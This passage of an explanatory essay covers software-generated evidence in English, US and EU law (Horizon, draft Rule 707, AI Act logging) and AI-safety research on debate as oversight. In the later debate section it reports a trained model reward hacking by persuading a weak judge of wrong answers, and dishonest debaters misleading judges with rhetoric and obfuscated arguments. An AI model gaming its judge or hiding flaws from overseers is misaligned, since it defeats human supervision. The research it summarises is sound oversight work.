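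In England, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 kept a computer-produced document out of a trial unless the side offering it showed that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. That side also had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made the contents inaccurate. In 1997 the Law Commission, the official adviser on law reform, recommended repealing section 69 without replacing it. Parliament did so, and since 2000 the criminal courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly at the relevant time. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) summarises the presumption as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise. If a defendant shows that the software may have malfunctioned, the prosecution has to prove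 that it didn't.

The Law Commission believed that most computer errors were either obvious or caused by people entering the wrong data, and that section 69 would become harder to comply with as systems grew more complex. Section 69 also required less proof than its wording suggests. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case, the House of Lords let a store detective vouch for the computer behind the shop's tills because she knew what it was supposed to do and had heard of no trouble with it, even though she could not have said what faults its makers had found.

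### What the sub-postmasters could not see

In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. The sub-postmasters who ran most branches were self-employed, and the Post Office held them liable for the difference when they had less cash than Horizon's records showed. The Post Office also prosecuted about 700 people itself between 1999 and 2015 in cases that involved Horizon's figures.

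A bug in Horizon could make an honest branch appear to have lost money. In 2015, staff at a branch serving Dalmellington, in Scotland, recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen stayed open after they confirmed it, so they pressed the key three more times, and Horizon recorded another £8,000 delivery each time. According to the system, the branch had now received £32,000, so its account was £24,000 short.

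A sub-postmaster who wants to rebut the presumption has to point to a fault like this one. But she can see only her own branch's transactions, which include four deliveries. The evidence of a software fault is in duplicates at other branches, the support desk's incident tickets and Fujitsu's Known Error Log, a database engineers used to recognize known problems.

Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, stood trial in October 2010 for stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for Fujitsu's error records and got very little. At about the same time, Post Office and Fujitsu staff met to discuss a bug that had made Horizon's central records disagree with the figures that dozens of branches saw. They noted that it might affect legal cases in which branches were disputing Horizon's data. Nobody told Misra about this, and the jury convicted her. She went to prison while pregnant.

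A system can be reliable by ordinary standards and still lead to many false accusations. Suppose 12,000 branches draw up accounts every month, and software faults create a false shortage in 1 account out of 10,000, or about 14 a year. The Post Office was bringing roughly 45 prosecutions a year, so false shortages could have accounted for almost a third of them even if the system was right 99.99 percent of the time.

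The error records emerged in a civil case. About 550 sub-postmasters, led by Alan Bates, sued the Post Office, which at first resisted disclosing the Known Error Log. After studying the log and the incident tickets, experts for both sides put the number of bugs with strong evidence of lasting effects on branch accounts at between 12 and 29. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser ruled that the early version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". He also found that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied.

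In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it. The judges found that the Post Office had treated shortfalls shown by Horizon, its unreliable accounting system, as definite losses, and had left the accused to prove that no loss had occurred. The other three appeals failed because those prosecutions had not depended on Horizon. Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions through the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024.

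The Post Office had a duty to disclose the faults it knew about, and the Court of Appeal relied heavily on its failure to do so. The presumption of reliability also did harm. A defendant needed the error records to rebut it, and as long as nobody rebutted it, the Post Office had little reason to look for errors.

An older scandal suggests that section 69 would not have been enough either. In the 1990s, while section 69 was still in force, some branches used an accounting program called Capture, and courts convicted sub-postmasters on its figures too. Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who has campaigned on both systems, told the House of Lords in March 2026 that there were fewer than 30 such cases, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). The first was on its way to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing it. When Beamish first raised the subject,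 the Post Office said it had no information on Capture, so campaigners and former users had to work out how the program had worked.

### English law after Horizon

In May 2022 a justice minister said the government had no plans to review the presumption, because it was widely used and a defendant could rebut it (Parallel Parliament, *Admissibility of Evidence*, 2022). But the next government asked for evidence on it between January and April 2025.

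The Ministry of Justice wanted to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, including Horizon's accounts and the output of AI. The reform would not cover material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. The Ministry also classed breathalyser readouts and phone extraction reports as recorded material. This is hard to defend, because extraction software has to interpret a phone's databases and can get a time zone wrong, just as the laptop agent did.

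In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed reinstating section 69 through an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill. She later withdrew the amendment, but Parallel Parliament gives its text. The minister, Baroness Levitt, accepted that the presumption could create "an enormous obstacle for defendants", but thought section 69 was far too broad for modern courts. Parallel Parliament's *All 5 Baroness Levitt contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* includes her examples of routine computer evidence: text messages, vehicle-licensing printouts, GP records and criminal records from the police national computer. She warned that the criminal courts could come to a standstill if prosecutors had to prove that every such system worked. She saw a stronger case for a rule about convictions that depend solely or mainly on computer evidence. Ten months after the consultation closed,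 her department was still evaluating the responses.

A redrafted amendment came before the Lords on 10 March. By then the government planned to keep the presumption and act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how the parties prepare and conduct a case. Lord Arbuthnot called the presumption an "absurdity" that Parliament would have to return to. Baroness Kidron called the plan a "quick fix" and asked how defendants could argue their case without proper access to the system that had produced the evidence. According to UK Parliament, the bill has since become the Victims and Courts Act 2026. The Starmer government, which made the plan, has ended, and English criminal courts still start from the presumption.

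Kidron's question is a good test for any new procedure. A rule requiring prosecutors to hand over records of known errors at the start would have given Misra much of what the claimants in *Bates* eventually got. She would have been worse off under a rule that only required defendants to state their objections earlier, because she didn't yet know what to object to.

### A match presented by an officer who pressed the button

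American law has no equivalent statute or reform debate about a general computer presumption, but its rules can let a machine's conclusion reach a jury with little proof that it is reliable. An expert who relies on AI has to satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the rules, points out in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that Rule 702 does not clearly apply when nobody testifies as an expert. One of his examples is a facial-recognition result presented by someone who merely "pressed the button".

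Suppose a shop's camera records a robber's face. A police officer uploads the picture to a facial-recognition system, which compares it with 500,000 custody photographs and returns a photo of the defendant. At trial, the officer tells the jury about the match. He doesn't know how the system works, but he has read that it confuses two people once in a million comparisons.

That sounds close to certainty. But the system made 500,000 comparisons, and if the robber's photograph isn't among them, the chance of at least one false match is

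1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^500,000

or about 39 percent, treating the comparisons as independent. A lawyer could bring this out by cross-examining an expert. The officer can only answer that he doesn't know.

The existing rules offer the defense a few objections, none of them certain to work. Before a jury sees evidence, the side offering it must authenticate it by showing that it is what they claim. For the output of a process or system, Rule 901(b)(9) calls for evidence that the process "produces an accurate result". This is a low bar in practice, because the judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could find that it does. Rule 902(13) lets a written certificate from a qualified person replace a live witness. Under the official note to that rule, the opponent can still object that the output is unreliable, but someone has to know enough to make that objection. The rule against hearsay, which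 generally stops witnesses from repeating what others said out of court, covers statements by people.

### The 2025 draft and the redraft

In August 2025, the committee published a draft Rule 707, its first attempt to close the gap. Machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet the requirements of Rule 702 if a human witness giving the same opinion would have to meet them. Those requirements include reliable methods reliably applied to the case. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments.

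Under an accompanying note, judges were to ask whether the training data were representative and whether anyone had validated the process in circumstances like those of the case (Thomson Reuters, 2026). If nobody could explain the process, judges should ordinarily exclude the evidence unless other proof, such as validation studies with a low error rate, made up for the missing explanation.

The committee did not change Rule 901(b)(9). *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, in the Texas Law Review, quotes a committee memo that called the reliability part of that rule "misplaced". The memo still advised against considering its repeal for now, partly because Rule 707 would not cover some devices, such as electric scales and blood pressure machines.

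Public comments were mixed. Most commentators thought "machine-generated" covered too much. Some wanted a duty to warn the other side, and some wanted requirements designed for AI instead of borrowed from Rule 702. Furman notes that separate requirements for AI would have an odd result, because the same AI output would face different rules depending on whether an expert presented it.

In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule, making three main changes. The new draft covers only artificial intelligence and makes the evidence admissible only if the other side gets reasonable notice. It also ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, although a judge may accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

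The new note is more useful to a second party than the old one. Under it, judges should review what records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. They should also consider whether independent evaluators and the opponent have access to the system, for instance through research licenses, and whether the opponent has learned as much about the process as a human expert would have had to disclose. Cybercheck would have done badly on almost all of these points.

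However, the rule itself requires only notice. A judge could note that a system deletes its records, still find it reliable because of a validation study, and admit the result.

The narrower scope may also exclude systems like Horizon. The redraft borrows a definition from a 2020 statute, under which artificial intelligence makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions", whereas Horizon mostly added up transactions. An American prosecutor relying on evidence from a similar accounting system could argue that the redraft didn't apply, though the system's output would plainly be "machine-generated" under the 2025 wording.

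The committee decided to have technology experts and lawyers examine the redraft at its fall meeting, rather than publish it for comment, and to use their advice in judging whether the rule is needed at all. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The article attributes this to concerns about burdens on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. Neither version of Rule 707 is in force. The redraft would need another round of public comment, so on the usual timetable it could not take effect before December 2029.

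### Experts, validation studies and waiting

The face match is a strong argument for always requiring an expert. A validation study might show how the system performs on thousands of well-lit pictures, but the robber's picture may be dark, blurred or taken from above. Somebody has to explain whether the study applies to that picture, and the defense needs to be able to question that person.

But experts testified live in the cases that went wrong. Adam Mosher testified in person to the juries that convicted Salah Mahdi and Adarus Black, so Rule 707 would not have applied to Cybercheck in their trials even if Ohio had adopted it. At Misra's trial, the prosecution called Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, to testify about Horizon. In 2013 a lawyer advising the Post Office concluded that Jenkins had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. Even if an expert employed by the maker knows the system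 better than anyone else in court, the court may not be able to rely on that expert to disclose its faults.

Supporters of validation evidence prefer a measured error rate to an expert's assurance. For some claims, the rate is fairly easy to measure. If a system made one false match per million comparisons, a test of 3 million comparisons between different people would have about a 5 percent chance of producing no false matches. A test that produces none is therefore decent evidence that the true rate is no higher than one in a million. Comparing 2,500 people's photographs with one another gives more than 3 million pairs, although the pairs aren't independent because each face appears in many of them. The photographs would also need to be as poor in quality as the robber's.

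The redraft seems about right in requiring an expert by default while letting unusually good tests take the expert's place. A defendant in an ordinary case doesn't have to accept a study she can't question, and courts don't have to keep hiring experts for a method whose errors are widely understood. Some public comments suggested that future systems might validate themselves, but a system's own report that it is reliable would be weak evidence without an outside test.

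Others would wait, arguing that courts have seen few problems so far and that a definition written now may be out of date by the time it takes effect. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties are already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The shortage of reported disputes is weak evidence against this claim because most American criminal cases end in guilty pleas. When a defendant pleads guilty after hearing about a face match, there is usually no ruling for a committee to count.

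### Treating AI statements as hearsay

In *Evidence Law's AI Problem and the Hearsay Solution*, forthcoming in the Harvard Law Review, Vanderbilt law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes another solution, which is to extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. He argues in the abstract, reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT named the defendant as the culprit. If a neighbor had named the defendant, the hearsay rule would generally keep the officer from repeating it.

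The hearsay rule is attractive because judges already apply it every day and it excludes a statement by default. An officer who knew nothing about the system could no longer put its answer before the jury merely because nobody had proved the system unreliable. The hearsay exceptions would then let in some AI statements.

The committee thought the hearsay rule probably doesn't fit, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. This objection is weaker than it seems, because the rule also applies to people who are dead or missing, and excludes their statements unless an exception applies.

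The exceptions are a bigger difficulty. Some depend on assumptions about people, such as that someone who blurts something out in shock has had no time to invent it. Others, such as the residual exception in Rule 807, would suit AI better. Rule 807 admits a statement with sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness if the other side gets notice, which is fairly close to the Rule 707 redraft.

The business records exception would be worse for a defendant like Misra. It covers records that a business makes routinely, and the opponent has to show that their source or preparation makes them untrustworthy. If Horizon's accounts had come under Bellin's wider definition of hearsay, an American court could have admitted them through this exception and left Misra to prove the fault, much as the English presumption did. Prosecutors would have more trouble getting the face match admitted, because the public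 records exception generally doesn't let them use the findings of a police investigation against a defendant.

### What can replace cross-examination

Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who attended the committee's May 2026 meeting as a guest, argued in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that a machine's output can mislead a jury in ways that resemble the failings of a human witness. A machine's designers may have built it to give false results, or it may express a result ambiguously or analyze the data wrongly. The oaths and cross-examination that defendants rely on to test human witnesses don't expose these faults, so Roth looked for safeguards that would.

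Roth's proposals include letting the defense test the machine before trial and disclosing the machine's earlier output on the same subject. American prosecutors must already hand over many of a human witness's earlier statements, so the defense can ask the witness about any inconsistencies. Roth also discusses calling the people who designed or operated the machine to testify, warning juries against trusting it too readily, and requiring other evidence to support some kinds of machine output.

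In the robbery case, the defense could submit other frames from the same camera to the facial-recognition system. If three frames taken a second apart matched three different men, the jury would learn far more from that than from a day of cross-examining the officer. The defense could also ask for the full list of candidates, since these systems often return a ranked list and the officer may have picked the third. Or it could add a photograph of the defendant's brother to the database and see who ranked first.

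The note to the Rule 707 redraft accepts some of this reasoning. It suggests that opponents might attack AI output with reports, data, their own experts and the system's inconsistent results, much as Rule 806 lets a party attack the credibility of a person whose hearsay statement the jury has heard. The note also advises judges to consider telling jurors that being produced by a machine doesn't make evidence reliable. Such an instruction is easy to give, but it doesn't help jurors decide whether this particular match is wrong. To find the three inconsistent frames, the defense needs the footage, the same version of the system and permission to use that system.

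### The EU's logging duties and right to explanation

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on the makers and users of AI systems well before any trial. It classes many facial-recognition systems used by police as high-risk. Under Article 12, such systems must be able to log events automatically. For remote biometric identification, which includes searching for a stranger's face in a database, the log must at least cover:

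- when each use started and ended
- the database that the system searched
- the input that led to a match
- the people who verified the result.

The third item has a gap. If the officer tried four frames and only the last one produced a match, the minimum log would show four uses but need not keep the first three pictures. The defense would most want those three, which resemble the contrary information that Cybercheck discarded.

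Makers and users must keep logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law says otherwise. Mendoza's case in Akron had been going on for two years before Cybercheck produced its report, so a police force that kept logs only for the minimum period could easily have deleted them before a trial.

The act also generally requires at least two competent people to verify a biometric match separately before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law may exempt the police from this requirement as disproportionate. When police use a biometric system to search recorded footage for a suspect, they may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person based only on the system's output, and they must document each use in the case file.

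Under Article 86, a person who suffers a legal or similarly significant effect from a decision based on a high-risk system has a right to ask whoever used the system to explain its role and the main elements of the decision. The right doesn't extend to the source code or the log. A police force might satisfy it by explaining that the system proposed the defendant as a candidate, that two officers compared the faces and agreed, and that detectives arrested him for this and other reasons. That would tell him how the system was used, but it wouldn't let him test the match. EU and national law can also restrict the right.

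The logging and verification duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that year EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as police biometrics. Public authorities that already have a system in use by then have until August 2030, unless the supplier significantly changes the system's design. Article 86 is in a part of the act that kept the August 2026 date, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk were also postponed. A suspect who invoked Article 86 today would probably face an argument about whether it applies yet.

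### One face match under each set of rules

The table applies each regime to the officer's testimony about the robber.

| Rules | What the prosecution must show about the system | What the defense gets |
|---|---|---|
| English presumption | Nothing about whether it was working, until the defense shows that it may have malfunctioned | Ordinary disclosure by the prosecution |
| US federal rules now | Enough for a reasonable jury to find its results accurate, unless the judge applies Rule 702 | Ordinary disclosure by the prosecution |
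| Rule 707, 2025 draft | That the match more likely than not meets the Rule 702 requirements | No new right to notice |
| Rule 707, 2026 redraft | The same, ordinarily through an expert | Reasonable notice, and a judge who considers access and records |
| Hearsay proposal | That a hearsay exception covers the match | Notice, if the prosecution uses the residual exception |
| EU AI Act | Nothing at trial, because national law decides what evidence a court may use | An explanation of the system's role, and logs that a court could order the police to produce |

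The English presumption fits this case badly. A system can produce a false match among 500,000 photographs without malfunctioning, since it may be making as many errors as its designers expected. Proof that it was "working correctly" would give the jury no information about the 39 percent. An English judge could still treat the match as expert opinion and refuse to hear it from an officer with no expertise. The prosecution would also have to prove that the name attached to the custody photograph was correct, because section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 requires proof that information people supplied to a machine was accurate.

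In a federal court today, the defense could argue that the officer's testimony was really expert evidence. Some judges would agree and exclude it, while others might admit it and let the jury decide its weight. Under either draft of Rule 707, the officer's testimony alone would fail because he can't show that the method is reliable or that anyone applied it reliably to this picture. It would probably fail under the hearsay proposal too, unless prosecutors found enough proof of trustworthiness to satisfy the residual exception.

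Prosecutors can often avoid all these rules by leaving the match out of the trial. In Detroit, a facial-recognition search in a watch theft case returned an old driver's license photograph of Robert Williams. Police put his picture in a lineup and showed it to a security contractor who had seen only the shop's video. She picked him out, and police arrested him in January 2020. Prosecutors later dropped the case. If it had gone to trial, they could have called the contractor instead of the officer who ran the search. The jury would have heard an ordinary eyewitness identification, and Williams's lawyers would have needed the police file to learn that his photograph had first come up in a facial-recognition search.

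## Debate: using one AI system to challenge another

Corey Pickett got access to TrueAllele's code because his lawyers had found an engineer who knew this kind of software. Most people who face a machine's finding have no such expert. Researchers in AI safety have studied whether a second AI system could do part of an expert's work, though their aim was to train AI systems whose answers people can't check for themselves.

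*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game for two AI systems and a judge. Both systems answer the same question, then take turns making a set number of short statements, each trying to expose flaws in the other's case. The judge, a person who may know much less than either system, picks the winner. A system learns which statements win by playing many games against copies of itself.

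For example, Alice may recommend Alaska for a vacation and Bob may recommend Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express passport service takes only two weeks. The choice now depends on how long that service takes, which the judge can look up without having to compare the beaches or the weather.

The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honest systems win and training rewards honesty. Irving and colleagues left the question of when the claim is true to experiments.

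### Narrowing a 10,000-line log to one line

Suppose a log lists 10,000 file operations on an employee's laptop. The company's AI system (A) reports that 412 of them copied a file to a USB stick. The employee's AI system (B) disputes that total, and the judge has time to read only one line of the log. Irving and colleagues describe a method for counting prime numbers that also works here.

1. A splits its total into 230 copies in lines 1 to 5,000 and 182 in lines 5,001 to 10,000. The judge checks that 230 and 182 make 412.
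2. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two smaller figures must be wrong. B picks the 182.
3. A splits the 182 into 95 copies in lines 5,001 to 7,500 and 87 in the rest. The judge adds them up, and B picks the 95.
4. They continue in the same way. Each round halves the range, so after at most 14 rounds only one line is left, line 7,316, which A has counted as a copy to the USB stick.
5. The judge reads line 7,316. It records a copy to a network folder, so A loses.

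If A's total had been right, A could have given true figures at every split, and any range B disputed would have led to a line that supported A. The judge does 14 additions and reads one line. A log of 10 million lines would take only ten more rounds. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves more generally that if debate can decide a problem at all, the number of items the judge needs to inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

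The judge has learned that 412 is wrong, but not what the right total is or who made the copies. She also has to know that line 7,316 is genuine, since debate is useless if the systems can fake what they reveal. She could check this by hashing the log and comparing the result with the custody record.

### What optimal debate can decide

Irving and colleagues also worked out how much a judge could decide in principle. They replaced the human judge with a procedure that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square. Without help, this judge can settle only fairly easy questions. If one AI system supplies an answer with a short proof, the judge can check that too. If a second system may reply, the judge can decide whether

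there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

where q is the question, x is Alice's statement, y is Bob's reply and H is the judge's verdict, with 1 for yes. Alice wins if she has a statement that no reply can defeat. Every further turn adds another "there is" or "for every".

If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal debate lets the judge decide any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. A spectator who knows only the rules can learn the answer by watching two perfect players play one game.

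The theorem assumes that both debaters always find the best statement, which may take unlimited computing power, and that the judge applies a fixed procedure without mistakes or prejudice. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and didn't expect real systems to reach it. In their one small experiment, two programs argued over which handwritten digit was in a picture, revealing single pixels to an image classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent.

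### Judges who could not read the story

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate in ordinary language, using questions about science fiction stories that only the debaters had read, so that the judge couldn't answer alone. Most of the human debaters were members of New York University's debate team. Judges picked the right answer 84 percent of the time after a debate, and 74 percent after talking to a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Debate had no advantage over a single adviser when GPT-4 did the arguing.

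In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters with the same kind of question. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo read the story, and each defended one of two answers over three rounds, in a transcript of at most 900 words. A program marked debaters' quotations from the story as verified if they matched the text exactly. The researchers told the judges to trust only verified quotations.

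| What the judge had | Human judges, correct | Language-model judges, correct |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser, wrong half the time | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also made the systems more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one most likely to convince a judge. This made judges less accurate when they heard from a single adviser, but more accurate when they heard from two debaters, because the debater with the right answer gained more from the extra skill.

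This result depended on the quotations. When the debaters could argue but not quote, language-model judges did worse, because the dishonest side could make up a different story. The judges did best when they saw only quotations, so the arguments helped the dishonest side more than the honest one. Someone who disputes an AI report would therefore do well to ask for the cited records before reading the explanation.

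A debater can quote the story accurately but leave out the next sentence. The other debater has also read the story and can quote that sentence.

### Debate against reading the evidence

When the judge can't see the story, any honest help is valuable. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore added tasks in which the judge had the same information as the debaters but less ability, such as mathematics, logic and science questions. The study used 128 questions from each of nine tasks. Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 argued, and four models of varying strength acted as judges.

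Debate beat the single adviser on every task. When only the debaters had the text, all the judges except the weakest did better with debate than when answering alone, but every judge did better still when it could read the text itself. On the other tasks, debate gave a small advantage or none over judges answering alone.

An adviser forced to argue for the wrong answer half the time is easy to beat. Kenton and colleagues also examined cases in which the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. In those cases, judges believed the adviser about equally often whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued back, the judges were much better at noticing a wrong answer, though slightly more likely to reject a correct one. That tradeoff would benefit an employee accused by a company's AI agent, and the company's lawyers might reasonably object to it.

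Newer models have long since surpassed the ones used in these experiments, but the finding about access still holds because it depends little on the models' skill. A judge should use debate to find the relevant page of the log, then read that page directly if they can.

### Stronger models and human judges

By 2026, researchers had tested debate with much stronger models, and the results were still mixed. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved a programming or logic problem and a second model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In three of the five combinations of models tested, including Claude Opus 4.6 judged by Opus 4.5, the judge scored 14 to 16 points higher with the critic than when it heard only the solver. In the other two, the critic made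 no difference.

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five combinations are too few to establish a rule. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing to the critic's opening statement, so users can save money by running a single critique.

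The same paper summarizes earlier studies of critic models, whose written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code. The critics also invented some flaws, like the people who sent fabricated reports to curl. The paper also describes a 2025 study in which Engels and colleagues compared debate with three other oversight games. For the same gap in skill between the supervisor and the system, the supervisor succeeded most often in debate. In all four games, the supervisor succeeded less often as the system became stronger.

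Irving and colleagues wanted to use debate for training, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did so with mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They rewarded a model for convincing a weaker judge that its answers were right. Without a critic, the model soon learned to convince the judge of wrong answers. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the model's peak accuracy from 72.6 to 74.7 percent. Training on the true answers gave 77.3 percent.

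The critic needed a word limit. In early runs without one, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. The judge would have rejected correct answers along with wrong ones. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this but also cut short some explanations that might have helped.

Two experiments published in October 2026 used human judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people and asked them about obscure scientific and technological developments. The researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken belief. Among participants who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, the share who chose the correct statement rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Among those who had a single adviser instead, the share was roughly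 unchanged, at 51.3 percent before and 48.8 percent after.

That supports debate, but more than four in ten judges were still wrong on questions with two possible answers. The percentages imply about 90 judges in the debate group and 80 in the adviser group, few enough that the nine-point difference between their final scores could easily be due to chance. Among language-model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9, though the fall could be chance.

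The other experiment is closer to an investigation. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AI systems argue about who had committed the crime in four detective stories. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both debaters had the whole story, but the 369 judges read only the debate. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to make them longer or to add professional jargon, logical fallacies or repeated appeals to facts the judge had read early on.

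In one study, rhetorical tricks moved judges' verdicts toward the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (uncertainty range 2.9 to 14.2). The study used only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six language models, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect. Only 30 percent of the judges could tell which side was using a trick, and those who could were less likely to favor that side.

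Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. If the two groups were about equal in size, that makes 52 percent overall, barely better than chance. Speaking order may not explain the gap, because the honest side always went first in the same two stories and second in the other two, and the first two stories may have been easier.

Judges who explained their verdict by citing physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those who relied on things like motive. This fits Khan and colleagues' finding that quotations alone worked better than quotations with arguments, although the judges who cited physical evidence may simply have been more careful readers.

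### Flaws that neither side can find

In the log dispute, B could find the error by counting the lines. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated-argument problem and had no solution for it.

Suppose someone multiplies two secret prime numbers of 1,000 digits each and publishes the result. Alice claims that the published number has no factors except 1 and itself. As with the log, she defends this by splitting the range of possible factors in half and claiming that neither half contains one. Bob can quickly show with a standard test that the number does have other factors. But to win he must say which half contains one, then which half of that half, and so on, more than 3,000 times. That would amount to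 factoring the number, which no published method can do in a reasonable time for a number like this. Bob therefore has to guess, and he will almost certainly end up in a range with no factor.

Alice doesn't need to know where the factor is either. The PSPACE theorem avoids the problem only because it gives Bob unlimited computing power.

A long forensic report can have the same structure. A company's agent might conclude that nobody controlled an employee's laptop remotely, based on 5,000 statements that particular programs and connections were harmless. The employee can show that someone typed commands on the laptop while she was on a plane without internet, so at least one statement is false, but her expert may not be able to find which. A court would at least hear her evidence about the flight, whereas the halving game would only let her attack the 5,000 statements.

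*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) removes the need to search. In its version of debate, an honest debater can win with a modest amount of computing even if the dishonest one has unlimited power, and the judge checks only a few steps. However, debaters must write out their whole argument in steps that a person could judge, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues explain in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). For the log, A would list all 10,000 lines with a running count. B would point to line 7,316, where the count goes up by mistake, and the judge would check that one step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that some arguments are too long for this, because a computation that is short for an AI system can take an impossible number of steps to write out for a person.

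Brown-Cohen and colleagues' own solution is prover-estimator debate. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each of them is to be true, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then has to pick one of his probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low. If she can't show that any of them is wrong, she loses.

In the factoring example, Alice might divide the range into 1,000 parts and claim that none contains a factor. Bob could reply that each part has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing one. Together, his figures imply that Alice's overall claim is false, but she can't tell which figure to dispute because she doesn't know where the factor is.

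This method can reject correct arguments. Suppose Alice's conclusion depends on 100 independent claims, all of them true. If Bob gives each a 99 percent chance, the chance that all 100 hold is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, so a sound argument looks doubtful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities change slightly. If any 50 of the 100 claims were enough to prove the conclusion, it would still look almost certain under Bob's estimates. An honest Bob can still defeat a false argument that isn't stable, so the method errs toward rejecting arguments.

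| Version of debate | What it assumes about the debaters | What an honest argument must be like |
|---|---|---|
| Original halving game | Each can find any flaw, however much computing it takes | It splits into smaller claims that together support the whole |
| Doubly-efficient | The honest side has limited computing power, and the other side may have more | Short enough to write out in full, in steps a person can judge |
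| Prover-estimator | The honest estimator has about as much computing power as the prover | It splits into claims whose exact probabilities aren't critical |

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), which studies the stability requirement further, notes that doubly-efficient debate solves a more limited class of problems, which prover-estimator debate was meant to widen. A chain of custody, for example, isn't a stable argument, because one missing signature can undermine the rest. It is also short enough to write out in full, so doubly-efficient debate would suit it better than prover-estimator debate.

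### Opposing experts, blind review and red teams

People have challenged one another's findings for much longer than AI systems have, with uneven results. In 2004 the FBI matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Two more FBI examiners, who knew what the first had concluded, confirmed the match, and so did an independent court-appointed expert. Spanish police, who had doubted the match for weeks, eventually traced the print to an Algerian man, but by then Mayfield had spent two weeks in custody.

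A blind reviewer examines the evidence without knowing what the first examiner concluded. In 2011, Bradford Ulery and colleagues tested 169 fingerprint examiners on prints whose source the researchers knew. The examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.1 percent of comparisons of prints from different people and missed 7.5 percent of true matches. Comparing the answers of examiners who had independently judged the same prints exposed every false match and most of the missed ones. The examiners knew it was a test, so they may have taken more care than usual.

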